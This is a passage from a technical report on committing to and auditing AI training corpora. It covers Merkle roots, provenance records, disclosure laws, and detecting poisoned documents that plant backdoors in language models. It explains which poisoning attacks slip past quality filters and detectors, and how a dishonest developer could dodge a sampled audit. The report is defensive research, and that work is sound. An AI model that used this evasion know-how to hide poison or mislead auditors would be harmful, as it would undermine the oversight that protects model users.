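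Most public deployments are for models. NVIDIA signs each version of the models in its NGC catalogue in this format, and OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that its partners have also built the format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. The evidence for datasets mostly describes plans. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents dataset signing as a future extension, and a conference talk, SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025), described how to extend the method to datasets. The release page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still listed the signing software as alpha in October 2025.

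*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) presents Apache Sourcelume, a more recent project that deals with datasets directly. It is a public registry where developers can publish records about their datasets and about what they trained a model on. They can also state that they don't disclose their data. Publishing a record there doesn't establish that it is true. The registry is meant to give each claim a fixed address and a common format so that other people can check it. Its founders tried the format on a real training corpus, DFM Mímir.

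These tools don't replace a Merkle tree over documents. The OpenSSF format lists files, and a large corpus usually comes in files that each hold many thousands of documents. To check one document against such a list, an auditor has to download the entire file that contains it. A developer can use both methods by putting the Merkle root in a small file and signing it along with the rest.

#### Keys and identities

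A signature is only as trustworthy as the signer's control of the key. Sigstore, the open-source system behind many of these tools, tries to spare developers from guarding a key for years. The signer logs in with an email address or another account, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs, and discards the key. A timestamp or an entry in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, later shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. *No, not RSA-2048* (2026), from the software security company Chainguard, disclosed a flaw in December 2026 that had let anyone with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers had fixed it in November, on the day Chainguard reported it. A root that many people had already copied from a public log would have been safe, since a forged signature can't change their copies.

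### How long a commitment lasts

Auditors may want to check a corpus ten years after training, so the cryptography has to last that long. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was valid but didn't name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The public therefore doesn't know whether it affects the signatures or hashes that protect datasets.

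A broken hash function would be worse than a broken signature scheme. If the signature scheme breaks, an attacker can sign new roots in the developer's name, but can't alter a root that witnesses and libraries already hold. A broken hash function could let the developer find other documents that fit the old root. The known threat from quantum computers is mainly to signatures. Dahme notes that a large enough quantum computer would break the common signature schemes, while SHA-256 would remain strong enough, and proposes signing dataset records with a newer scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

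NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to be ready to replace their algorithms. A log can't change its hash function once it is running, so Laurie and colleagues require the operator to freeze a log whose hash function has become unsafe and start a new one. A developer could prepare by publishing two roots for the same corpus, each made with a different hash function, so that a cheat would have to defeat both. If there is only one root and its hash function begins to look weak, the developer has to build a new tree and publish its root while people still trust the old one. This requires the original documents, not just their hashes.

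## Recording where each document came from and how it was processed

A Merkle root fixes the text of a corpus but doesn't show where the text came from, because a developer can include an invented page with an invented source label and still compute a valid root. A provenance record states a document's source, capture time and processing, but it is evidence only if an auditor can check it against something the developer doesn't control. For pages from Common Crawl, an auditor can use the public archive, and can trace one page to the server's original response by downloading about 13 kilobytes. For a developer's private crawls, licensed data and model-written text, the auditor mostly has to trust the developer. The disclosure laws now in force in the EU and California don't require the hashes that these checks need.

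### A record for one page

Common Crawl publishes an index entry for every page it captures. Its guide to these entries, *CDXJ Index*, uses the "Get started" page of Common Crawl's website as its example. The table below expands that entry into a full provenance record. The values a developer would have to add are invented, but they follow the Olmo 3 filters as Graf and colleagues describe them.

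| Field | Value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Common Crawl's "Get started" page | Common Crawl |
| Time of capture | 16 October 2025, 19:21:09 UTC | Common Crawl |
| Crawl release | CC-MAIN-2025-43 | Common Crawl |
| Position in the archive | File name, then 12,695 bytes from byte 160,581,106 | Common Crawl |
| Digest of the content | SHA-1, beginning ZWUFCT57 | Common Crawl |
| Licence | None found | Developer |
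| Extraction | Resiliparse, with its version and settings, and the SHA-256 hash of the resulting text | Developer |
| Language filters | English probability 0.97 (must exceed 0.65); 41 common English words (at least 2) | Developer |
| Quality filter | Topic: software; score 0.62 (threshold for this topic: 0.40) | Developer |
| Later cuts | One repeated passage, with its position | Developer |
| Parent document | None | Developer |
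| Copies in the training mix | 2 | Developer |

The parent field matters when a language model has rewritten a page or produced new text from it. The record then needs the hash of the original page, the exact model version, the prompt and the sampling settings.

An address and a month are not enough to identify a text. The same crawl release contains another capture of this page, made less than two days earlier, with a different digest. The file name and byte position identify the exact capture. Capture times can also be wrong. Some records in the August 2018 crawl have timestamps from February 2009, presumably because a clock was wrong.

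The digest is a SHA-1 hash, which Common Crawl writes in Base32 rather than the hexadecimal that most tools print. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Outsiders still can't create a page that matches an existing page's digest, but a website owner working with a dishonest developer could prepare a clean page and a poisoned one with the same digest, serve the clean page to Common Crawl, and give the developer the poisoned one to train on. The developer should therefore also commit to a SHA-256 hash of the archived response, and the auditor should compute that hash from the archive's copy.

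### Re-running the pipeline

Suppose the developer has committed to each provenance record along with the text. The auditor picks document numbers at random after the root is public, so that the developer can't prepare particular documents for inspection. If the "Get started" page comes up, the check goes like this:

1. The developer hands over the document, its provenance record and the inclusion proof.
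2. The auditor asks Common Crawl's server for just the 12,695 bytes at the recorded position, decompresses them into about 66 kilobytes, and compares the hashes.
3. The auditor runs the same version of the extraction program on the response and compares the hash of the output with the recorded one.
4. The auditor runs the filters and checks that the scores match the record and clear the thresholds.
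5. The auditor makes the recorded cuts and checks that the result is the text under the Merkle root.

The fifth step confirms what the developer cut from the page but not whether the cut was justified. Whether a passage is a repeat depends on the rest of the corpus, so the auditor would have to reprocess the whole crawl to test this fully. The auditor can check for added text without reproducing the deduplication, because deduplication only removes text. If the final document contains a sentence that isn't in the archived page, either the developer added it or the record is wrong.

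The number of documents to sample depends on how rare the false records are. If 1% of records are false, a random sample of 300 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 250 are false in a corpus the size of Dolma 3 Mix, the auditor needs about 46 million documents for the same chance. At 13 kilobytes each, that is about 600 gigabytes of downloads, which is large but feasible because no human has to read the documents. This check would catch only documents that differ from their source, so a poisoned comment that a stranger really posted under the apple-tree article would pass all five steps.

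Sampling from the corpus also can't reveal pages that the developer quietly left out. To find those, the auditor has to run random captures from the crawl through the pipeline and check whether the survivors are in the corpus. Only about one web document in 80 reached the final Olmo 3 mix, so the auditor would need about 24,000 captures to get 300 survivors. If the developer chose some pages at random, the auditor also needs the random seed.

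#### Steps that don't repeat exactly

Even with the right software, a classifier can give slightly different scores on different hardware. If the cutoff for English probability is 0.65, a page that scores 0.6501 on the developer's machines might fail on the auditor's. The developer and auditor can agree on a tolerance in advance, and the auditor can then count the documents that score within that tolerance of the cutoff. If there are few, they hardly matter.

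Rewriting by a language model is much harder to repeat because the model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a company that offers a model over the internet can change or withdraw it. The auditor may only be able to compare the rewritten page with the original and look for added claims.

A developer could also run the pipeline inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it ran. Akgül and colleagues include such statements as an option in their scheme for verifying fine-tuning. Signed statements would help with private data that the auditor isn't allowed to see, and with steps that can't be repeated. But the auditor has to trust the chip's maker, and the statements cover only what happened after the data entered the machine.

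### Where the trail ends

Many developers don't rely only on Common Crawl. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*, for example, says that the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, collects freely available web pages. An auditor can check a page from a private crawl against the live page, but the live page may have changed since the crawl. Common Crawl may have a capture from about the same time, but as the "Get started" page shows, two genuine captures can differ after less than two days. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of forgery. A developer could make later forgery harder by publishing a Merkle root of each day's captures in a transparency log as the crawler runs. They could still invent a page that day, but they couldn't falsely claim two years later that a poisoned document had been among that day's captures.

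In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a more drastic solution, a public data trust that would crawl the web itself, document the data and its defects, including signs of poisoning, and license the result to commercial developers. Their main aim was to give the public some power over AI companies and a share of the revenue, but the trust would also give auditors an independent copy of all the data. However, it would be a single point of failure, and Chan and colleagues worry that a government could press it to remove politically inconvenient facts.

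Licensed data, such as a publisher's books, has no public copy. The publisher could sign a hash of the files it delivered, so that the developer couldn't later claim that other text came from the same deal. To check more than this, an auditor would need the publisher's permission to read the files.

If a model wrote a document, a complete record of the document's origin must include the record for that model, whose training data may have been poisoned. That record must in turn include the records for any earlier models that wrote some of the training data, and so on. Reading the document can't replace these records, because a model can pass on a behaviour through text that never mentions it, as when one model's number lists taught another model to answer in German.

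#### False pages and unknown writers

Website owners can recognise a crawler by its name or network address and send it a different page from the one people see. Common Crawl would then hold an accurate record of a page that no human visitor saw. Its archive records the server's network address and that the example page was fetched over an encrypted connection, but such a connection leaves no proof that an outsider could check later, so an auditor has to trust Common Crawl's account of what the server sent. Comparing captures by several crawlers on different networks would expose some of these substitutions, although honest websites also vary their pages by country or device.

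A page's address also doesn't reliably show who wrote its text. In the work of Graf and colleagues, the attacker doesn't own any of the websites, and the record for a poisoned page would correctly name a respectable site. A developer could record which parts of the extracted text came from comment sections, so that an auditor could treat an article and its comments as separate sources. The developer would have to do this during extraction, while the page's structure is still available.

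Honest mistakes can also make documents hard to trace. FinePDFs is an open corpus of text from PDF files in Common Crawl, and each document has a field for the archive file it came from. In *The "file_path" data field appears to primarily contain cc-index paths*, a user named lnstrument reported that many entries, possibly most, instead point to an index file. The byte position is for the archive file, so anyone who wants one of these documents must first download nearly a gigabyte of index to locate it. The information was recoverable, but an automated audit would have failed on these documents.

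### Formats for provenance records

Several industries have designed formats for such records, each for its own purpose:

| Scheme | What one record describes | Hashes | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's index | One capture of a page | SHA-1 of the content | Researchers and corpus builders |
| Croissant | A dataset's files, structure and licence | A field for the SHA-256 of each file | Dataset hosts such as Hugging Face and Kaggle |
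| Data & Trust Alliance standards | A dataset's source, history and permitted uses | None | Companies that buy or exchange data |
| C2PA content credentials | One media file and its edits | A signed hash that ties the record to the file | Camera makers, publishers and AI companies |
| in-toto and SLSA | One run of a process, with its inputs and outputs | Hashes of the outputs, and usually of the inputs | Software developers |

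Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, makes datasets easy for software to find and load. It works at the level of files, so one entry may cover many thousands of documents. Standards from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, cover what a buyer's lawyers would want to know, such as who issued a dataset and what its licence allows.

C2PA is a coalition of technology and media companies whose credentials are attached to an image, video or other file. OpenAI uses them as one of several ways to mark content made or edited with its systems. The credentials could help with image datasets, but few ordinary web pages have them, and a text extractor would probably discard them.

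The software industry's formats come closest to recording what a data pipeline did. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement that lists the outputs of a process with their hashes and describes how they were produced. SLSA specifies what the statement should contain for a software build, including the inputs, the settings and the system that ran it. A developer could issue one attestation for each stage of the pipeline, with the Merkle roots of its input and output documents. An auditor who found a forged document could then identify the stage where it first appeared. The attestations wouldn't contain the filter scores of individual documents, so the developer would have to include those with the text under the Merkle root.

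In all the signed formats, a signature shows who made a statement but not whether the statement is true. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, notes that the metadata in content credentials gives context about a file's origin but can't by itself show whether the content is true.

#### How accurate existing records are

Nobody has measured how often provenance records for web corpora are wrong, but there is good evidence about licences. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of AI datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, mostly ones for fine-tuning. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. Most of these errors were probably careless rather than dishonest, since the original terms get lost when people copy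 and repackage datasets.

These figures are for licences of whole datasets, which are much easier to record than the licences of billions of pages. Common Crawl's index doesn't have a licence field. Sites' instructions to crawlers aren't a reliable substitute, because many contain errors or omissions and some contradict the site's own terms of service. A developer who commits to such metadata without checking it makes a permanent record of other people's mistakes. The record still shows what the developer believed at the time, but an auditor shouldn't treat a licence field as a fact about the page.

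### What the law and official guidance ask for

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of what they trained it on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models put on the market before then have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

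The level of detail varies with the source:

- For public datasets, the provider names and links each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind.
- For its own crawls, the provider names the crawlers, gives the months of collection, and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, it says only whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else.
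- For model-written data, it names any models on the market that produced it and describes the others.

Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer who trains on it can name it, link to it and describe in general terms how they chose the pages, without listing any domains. A developer who crawled the same pages directly has to list the largest domains. A small gardening site would rarely appear in either developer's summary. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain.

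The summary is just as vague about the size of the corpus. The provider ticks one of three boxes, and the middle one covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Dolma 3 Mix falls in that range, and so would a corpus 5,000 times smaller. The template has no field for a hash. The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used particular works. The Commission designed the summary to help people exercise legal rights, such as copyright, while protecting trade secrets, so it shouldn't be judged as an audit record.

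California's AB 2013 similarly requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation with twelve items, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range), whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned the data, and when the developer collected and first used it. The law has applied since January 2026 to systems released from 2022 onwards, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. It doesn't require hashes either, but the date of first use would help an auditor check whether a Merkle root is older than the training run.

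xAI is challenging the law in court. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend it while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed, and argues that its data is a trade secret. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, expected the appeal court to rule before the end of the year, according to its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

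#### Guidance from security agencies

The NSA's guidance is the only one of the three texts that recommends hashes, and it is voluntary. Its authors include the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that curators attach a cryptographic hash to every item of raw data in a dataset, and that users check the hashes as they download and discard anything that doesn't match. It also recommends that developers keep a signed, append-only database of where data came from and what happened to it. Whoever changes an item should sign the new version and store it as a separate entry. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and look for the changes.

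| Text | Legal force | Smallest unit it covers | Asks for hashes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU template | Binding, with fines | A dataset or a website's domain | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Binding | A dataset | No |
| NSA guidance | Voluntary | A single item of data | Yes |

The agencies offer little for web crawls, though. They point out that no trusted curator ever approved an original version of a web page, so there is nothing trustworthy to hash. They advise using content only if it appears on many different websites, and recommend that organisations without the resources to check their data avoid web crawls until a better system exists. They are right that a hash can't show whether a page is clean, but a hash of the response the crawler received still stops a developer from swapping the page later.

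In their guidance, the agencies suggest adding clean data to reduce the effect of a small number of poisoned examples, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on whether this works. The agencies also misread the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia as the share that attackers could poison.

### What developers publish

Companies were slow to comply with the EU's rule. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller providers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five against 242 criteria for how clear, complete and usable they were:

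| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Phi-4 document's answer to whether Microsoft had used public data was a sentence about obeying privacy laws. The document wasn't presented as the official summary, so its low score may be a little harsh. A high score doesn't show that a provider was very open. Bria did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template has almost no questions about licensed data. The scores also measure how well providers filled in the template, not whether their answers match the data.

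Large companies have since begun to publish summaries. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind that assessment, now covers 80 summaries but still finds many of them vague or incomplete. The lab also cites press reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance. The office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

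OpenAI states that the types and quantities of data disclosed in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) apply to GPT-6 Astra and all later releases in that model's lifecycle, so one summary may cover several different sets of weights. Changes to a summary can also be hard to follow. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) assesses the summary for an earlier model, using a copy that OpenAI had last updated on 26 June. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives 29 July as its last update but is still labelled "v1". A reader who has only the later copy can't tell what changed.

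The size bands have proved as uninformative as their definitions suggest. On a personal blog, Maynard compared 11 summaries and found six in the top band and five in the middle one. The top band included xAI's Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters.

Developers of open corpora publish far more. The Allen Institute released the documents for Olmo 3, so anyone can test its account of the processing. Each row of FineWeb contains the text, the page's address, the capture time, the name of the crawl, the archive file, the archive's identifier for the capture and a language score. The rows omit the capture's byte position in that file, but Common Crawl's index supplies it. An outsider can therefore trace a FineWeb document back to the archive without asking permission. The rows also lack a hash of the text. Publishing a dataset doesn't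 by itself show that a particular model was trained on it.

Closed developers have commercial and legal reasons not to release their text, but those reasons don't apply to publishing a hash. A developer could commit to every document and its provenance record under a salted Merkle root, and publish only the root and the number of documents. The root would fit in one of the optional comment boxes already in the EU template. If a dispute later reached a court or a regulator, the developer could disclose the records for the pages in question, and the other side could check them against the root to confirm that they weren't fabricated for the dispute.

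## Auditing the contents of a committed corpus

An accurate provenance record can lead an auditor to the site where a poisoned comment appeared, but only after someone notices the comment. Current methods are fairly good at finding poison that is plentiful or already identified, but poor at finding a few hundred unfamiliar poisoned documents among hundreds of millions, which may be enough to create a simple backdoor. Reading a random sample requires the fewest resources. Searching for known material requires an index of the whole corpus, and screening every document requires still more because people have to check the false alarms.

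### Reading a random sample

Suppose *k* of the *N* documents in a corpus are poisoned, and the auditor draws *n* documents at random. Each draw misses the poison with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*. When *k*/*N* is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−*nk*/*N*), and the chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is

*P* ≈ 1 − e^(−*nk*/*N*)

For a 95% chance, *nk*/*N* has to be about 3, so the auditor needs about 3*N*/*k* documents. The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at an average of 1,000 tokens each. At that average, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens has 15 billion documents.

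| Documents in the corpus | Poisoned documents | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 260 million | 26,000 | 30,000 |
| 260 million | 250 | 3.1 million |
| 15 billion | 250 | 180 million |

One person would need almost 90 working years to read 3.1 million documents at three minutes each. The reader also has to recognise the poison. Someone who spots only half of the poisoned documents has to read twice as many. If the poison is ordinary prose, the reader may never spot it, and then a larger sample doesn't help.

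Sampling works much better against large attacks. In their strongest experiments, Hu and colleagues added about half a million poisoned documents to 100 billion tokens. That is roughly 0.5% of the documents at the same assumed length, so 600 random draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If an auditor who can recognise poison reads 3,000 randomly drawn documents and finds none, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the corpus is poisoned. In a corpus of 260 million documents, almost 260,000 could still be poisoned.

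Provenance records can reduce the number of documents an auditor needs to sample. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. If the corpus had the same share, an auditor concerned only with comments could sample only those pages and would need about 106,000 documents instead of 3.1 million.

#### Drawing the sample after the commitment

As with the provenance checks, the auditor must draw the sample after the Merkle root is public. A dishonest developer who knew in advance which 3.1 million documents would be sampled could keep that 1.2% of the corpus clean and put poisoned documents anywhere else.

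The random numbers used to choose the sample should come from something nobody could have known when the developer published the root, such as a later public lottery draw. If the sample were computed from the root itself, the developer could change the salt of one document, recompute the 28 hashes between that document and the root, and check whether the new sample misses all the poison, repeating until it does. If a sample has a 95% chance of catching the poison, this would take about 20 tries on average.

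### Searching for known material

The best-known audit of a web-scale dataset found something even rarer than 250 documents in 260 million, because the auditors already had fingerprints of what they were looking for. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory checked LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material, using cryptographic hashes to find exact copies and perceptual hashes to find altered ones (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). It found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008 (samleecole, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*). The group had checked only part of the dataset (SiliconANGLE, 2023, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*), so the full number was probably higher.

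LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it immediately. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the dataset against lists of links and image hashes from child protection organisations (LAION, 2024). The Decoder reports that LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report, leaving 5.5 billion image-caption pairs. Many of the removed links were probably dead already. The removed links made up about one in 2.5 million of the total, so a random sample would have needed more than seven million links for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

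Cleaning the dataset didn't change the models already trained on it or the copies that other people held. Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford group advised anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and that it isn't always clear which image generators were built on LAION data. If each developer had committed to its image addresses in a tree sorted by address, an auditor could have asked for proof of whether each of the 2,236 links was included.

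There is no comparable list of fingerprints for poisoned text, but an auditor can search the corpus for any known examples, such as documents from a published attack or a phrase that made another model misbehave.

#### Searching text

Searching trillions of words for a phrase is fast if a program has first built a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. The endings of the word *banana*, for example, are sorted as a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The two that begin with "an" are next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list and count them without reading the whole list.

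*Infini-gram* (2024) describes an engine for searching corpora that total 5 trillion tokens. On one of them, it counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes seven bytes per token, or about 42 terabytes for Dolma 3 Mix. In *Infini-gram mini* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues use a compressed index that is 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. Compression makes searches slower, and a 1,000-character query can take 25 seconds, but this delay hardly matters for an audit.

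Examining a corpus is cheap by the standards of AI development. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which describes tools for analyzing corpora, gives a price of $9.46 an hour for a machine with 224 processors. At that rate, 50 days would cost about $11,000, although indexing needs a machine with fewer processors and more memory. The same tools can count the web domains in C4, an older web corpus, for about a dollar, and an auditor could compare the results with a list of known propaganda sites.

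Exact search finds only the words that the auditor thought of, but searching for pieces of a text allows for small differences. To find out whether corpora contained questions from public tests, Xu, Liu and colleagues split each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in the corpus. A stray space affects only a few of the pieces. They found heavy contamination, up to 40% for one reading comprehension test.

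#### Searching by address

Sometimes an auditor knows where poisoned text came from but not its contents. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One is Poison Fountain, a service that lets website owners answer crawlers with text and code containing deliberate errors. It generates a new response to every request, so the fingerprint of one response won't match the next. The researchers collected eight addresses where Reddit users had reported such tools running. They looked these up in Common Crawl's index, downloaded the archived pages and checked the contents. The archive contained tool output from three of the eight addresses, totaling 564 distinct documents from the first half of 2026.

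They then looked for the same sources in FineWeb. Only one of the three, a site running Nepenthes, had pages from the period FineWeb covers. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. They searched two crawls containing more than 443 million FineWeb documents in total and found one page from the maze, with a timestamp that matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. Without the addresses and capture times in FineWeb's records, they would have had to find the page by its text alone.

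### Screening every document

An auditor who has no known text or address to look for can use a classifier to score every document in the corpus. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean documents. In a corpus of 260 million, it will flag about 260,000 clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged documents is poisoned. Checking them all at three minutes each would take one person about seven working years. In a corpus of 15 billion documents, the classifier would wrongly flag 15 million.

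False alarms matter less to a developer who only wants a clean corpus, because the developer can discard every flagged document unread and lose only 0.1% of the data. An auditor has to decide whether the corpus is poisoned, and can't do that from a set of 260,000 flagged documents.

For the developer, the harder problem is catching enough of the poison. If 100 documents are too few to implant a behaviour, as in the gibberish experiments, a filter has to bring the number below that:

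| Poisoned documents before filtering | Share the filter must catch to leave fewer than 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | More than 60% |
| 1,000 | More than 90% |
| 10,000 | More than 99% |

An attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents. A filter's average catch rate can also be misleading, because documents from the same attack tend to resemble each other. A filter that catches 90% of poison across ten attacks may have caught everything from nine and nothing from the tenth.

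#### What current filters catch

Ordinary quality filters don't reliably catch poison. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested Poison Fountain's output on reconstructions of four public pipelines, three for text (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM) and one for code (StarCoder2). Three people first checked 322 of Poison Fountain's documents and found at least one false fact, misused function or logical error in 68% of them. The table shows how much of each kind of material survived filtering.

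| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% | |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% | |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% | |
| Poison Fountain code | | | | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered code from GitHub | | | | 95.0% |

The pipelines filtered documents by their surface features and did not check whether they were true. The poisoned code passed almost as often as real code. The poisoned text passed two of the three pipelines more often than ordinary web pages did, mainly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. Most of the rejected poisoned text broke a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which genuine manuals broke even more often. A classifier trained to recognise educational pages rated the poisoned text slightly higher than FineWeb's own pages.

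Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on poison from three published attacks known to work on models. The poisoned documents survived about as often as their clean versions, with rates differing by at most 6.4 percentage points. They didn't train any models on Poison Fountain's output, so it isn't clear how much harm it would do.

Filters for poisoned data often flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this approach on three poisoned fine-tuning datasets, keeping the false-alarm rate below 5%. The filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two. The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones, so a filter for unusually predictable text would have worked well in two of the datasets. But an auditor wouldn't know in advance whether to flag unusually predictable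 text or unusually unpredictable text.

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports much better results for pairs of images and text. It ranks examples by several features and removes those near the top of several rankings. On average it caught 98.4% of the poison and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean data. A developer might accept that loss, but an auditor using a detector with the same error rates on 260 million documents would have to sort through about 14 million false alarms to find the 246 poisoned documents it caught. The method also failed against some attackers who adapted to it.

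#### Looking for groups

Examining the flagged documents in groups is more promising. An attacker has to teach the model the same association hundreds of times, so the poisoned documents should share a feature, such as a rare phrase followed by the same kind of text. False alarms are more likely to be unrelated to each other. If a program can sort 260,000 flagged documents into a few thousand groups, a person can check one or two from each.

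*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tests a related idea on the document collections that chatbots search while answering, looking for answers that recur suspiciously often in the retrieved documents. The method is less sensitive when the attacker plants only a few documents, and false alerts still outnumber real detections if attacks are rare. Grouping would also be less useful if the trigger were something ordinary, such as a company's name, since many harmless documents also contain it.

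### Having a language model read everything

A language model can follow instructions that a simple classifier can't, such as to flag any document that links an odd phrase to a command. Companies that offer models over the internet charge by the token. The table assumes $0.10 per million tokens for a small model and $3 for a large one, and leaves out the cost of the instructions and the model's short answers:

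| Corpus | Tokens | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the experiments of Souly and colleagues | 260 billion | $26,000 | $780,000 |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 5.93 trillion | $593,000 | $17.8 million |
| 15 billion documents | 15 trillion | $1.5 million | $45 million |

Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as having the model read it. Having a model read its own training corpus therefore adds about a third to the computation used to pretrain it. Using a model a tenth of the size to read the corpus adds about a thirtieth, which a well-funded developer and some regulators could afford.

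The auditor could also have the model read only a random sample. Reading 3.1 million documents would cost about $300 with the small model, and the sample would contain about three of the 250 poisoned documents. But the proportion of false alarms would stay the same. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents, it would flag 3,100 of them along with those three.

Cost is therefore less of an obstacle than accuracy. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the same written criteria as their human readers, the models' labels often disagreed with the humans'. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.92. Those documents all came from a service that advertises its errors, and the readers knew what kinds of error to look for. An auditor of a pretraining corpus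 would know much less about which sources contain errors and what kinds to expect.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested whether a language model and three statistical methods could find 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. In most settings, they found none. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary, well-written exercises with nothing harmful in them. Poison made up nearly 2% of the dataset, about 20,000 times the share that 250 documents would have in a corpus of 260 million.

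One way to help the model is to first work out what it should look for. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a judge that reads up to 1,000 examples, decides whether they share a suspicious theme, and then checks every example in the dataset for it. This makes sense for a small dataset with plenty of poison. In a pretraining corpus with 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, a random sample of 1,000 would include a poisoned one only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the judge would almost never identify the theme. Even in small datasets, some poison can survive filtering because its effect doesn't depend on anything suspicious in the text.

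### Checks designed for web pages

Treating comments separately, as Graf and colleagues propose for developers, would also help an auditor. If 3.4% of pages have comments, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 8,800 pages in a corpus of 260 million if it checked only those with comments, instead of 260,000 if it checked every page. It could also score each comment separately, so that a respectable article around it wouldn't raise the score.

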